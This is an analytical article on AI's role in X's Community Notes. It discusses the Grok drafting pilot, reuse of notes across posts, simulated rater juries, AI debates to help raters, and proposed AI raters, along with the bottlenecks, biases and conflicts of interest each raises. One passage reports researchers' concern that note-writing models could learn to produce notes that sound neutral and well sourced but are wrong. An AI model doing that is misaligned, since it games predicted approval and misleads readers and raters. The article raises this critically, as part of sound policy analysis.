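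In Collaborative Notes, X's pilot with Grok, Grok consults any existing notes when it drafts a single text for the post, but people have to rate that text again each time it changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* found that X published these notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, and that they took longer to reach a verdict. The researchers identify a lack of ratings as a key bottleneck. They also found that revision generally made the notes more helpful, but this did not solve the problem. Most of the notes were on posts with no other notes, which probably explains some of the difference.

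When the pilot began, Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, said the same cycle of suggestions and revisions might suit AI writers if it worked well, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. The pilot averaged about 1.8 versions per post. At that rate, the Community Writer's 40,000 submissions in June would have become 72,000 versions.

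Reusing notes that raters have already approved looks more promising. Li and colleagues suggest that software could recognise when another post repeats a claim and attach the existing note. Publishing twenty separate notes on the same claim takes at least 200 ratings, ten for each. If X instead published one note after ten ratings and asked three people to check each of the other 19 matches, the total would be 67.

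Those checks matter because a note that is accurate under one post can be irrelevant under another, such as a post that repeats a rumour to mock it. Li and colleagues warn that unwanted matches could damage trust, and raise the possibility of letting users vote against a match without voting against the note. Reuse would not have helped the accurate notes on the Los Angeles election rumour, because raters never approved any of them.

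### Simulated juries

Supernotes also tested notes before anyone rated them. The language model wrote many candidates, and software predicted how a jury of raters with different views would judge each one. The software then ran these predictions through the bridging algorithm and chose the candidate with the highest score. Li and colleagues propose using similar predictions to train the models that write notes. The Community Writer already uses a related check for helpfulness.

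This can save a lot of ratings, but the predicted score of the chosen note will tend to be too high. Suppose a model writes 20 candidates that all deserve a score of 0.35, and the jury's predictions are typically off by 0.10. The highest prediction will average about 0.54, well above the publication threshold, even though the chosen note is no better than the rest. The jury's errors influence its choice more as it compares more candidates.

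A jury also predicts approval, which isn't the same as accuracy. Li and colleagues worry that models could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They also expect notes to become bland if every writer aims for the same predicted score. Human raters can catch some of these problems if they check the sources instead of just responding to the tone.

### Help for human raters

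To make that checking easier, Li and colleagues suggest having two AI systems debate a note. One would look for misquoted sources, counter-evidence and faulty reasoning, and the other would defend the note. The rater would then decide which side had the better case.

Giving raters a debate to read might be most useful for claims that are hard to check, since notes on those claims get fewer ratings. If it cut the time per rating from 1.5 minutes to one, raters could produce 50% more ratings in the same hours. But they might spend the time they save on something else, and reading a debate could easily take longer than checking a link. The researchers describe the idea but don't test it.

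A subtler problem is that all raters would read the same debate. Truong and colleagues note that crowd judgments work poorly when people don't judge independently. If a shared debate made raters' errors correlate at 0.2, ten ratings would contain only about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. X might then need more ratings per note. It could reduce the problem by showing the debate to only some raters, or by using different models for different raters.

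### AI raters

Mantzarlis predicted in July 2025 that X would eventually let AI rate notes. Within a year, the R Street Institute was recommending it. The institute proposed training several models on past human ratings, with each model representing a different political outlook. Their first assessments would help people find the notes worth rating. X would label AI ratings, review their quality and give them less weight than human ones.

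Giving AI ratings a lower weight isn't much of a safeguard if they are almost free. Suppose five people give a note adjusted ratings that average 0.2, below the publication threshold of 0.4. Twenty AI raters then give it 0.6 on average, and each counts a quarter as much as a person. Together they have as much influence as the five people, so the average rises to 0.4. X would also have to limit the total influence of AI ratings on each note.

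AI ratings may add little new information. An AI rater trained on similar data to the Community Writer's helpfulness check would tend to approve whatever that check let through, including its mistakes. It could also be badly out of date on breaking news, where past ratings are a weak guide to what people will think.

Li and colleagues base the programme's legitimacy on human judgment, and Miller and colleagues call it a founding principle that users, not X or an AI, control what appears. It is uncertain whether readers would trust notes less if AI helped rate them, since neither paper tests this. Whatever the effect on trust, X would have a conflict of interest if its models helped approve notes, because its own software writes about half of those published.

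The objection is weaker if AI ratings affect only the order in which people see notes and never count towards a verdict. Even then, a note at the bottom of the list may get too few ratings to be published. The Community Writer's filters discard only its own drafts, but an AI that sorts the whole queue could make raters less likely to see notes that other people wrote. X could keep part of the queue in random order and check whether raters approve of notes that the AI would have put last.
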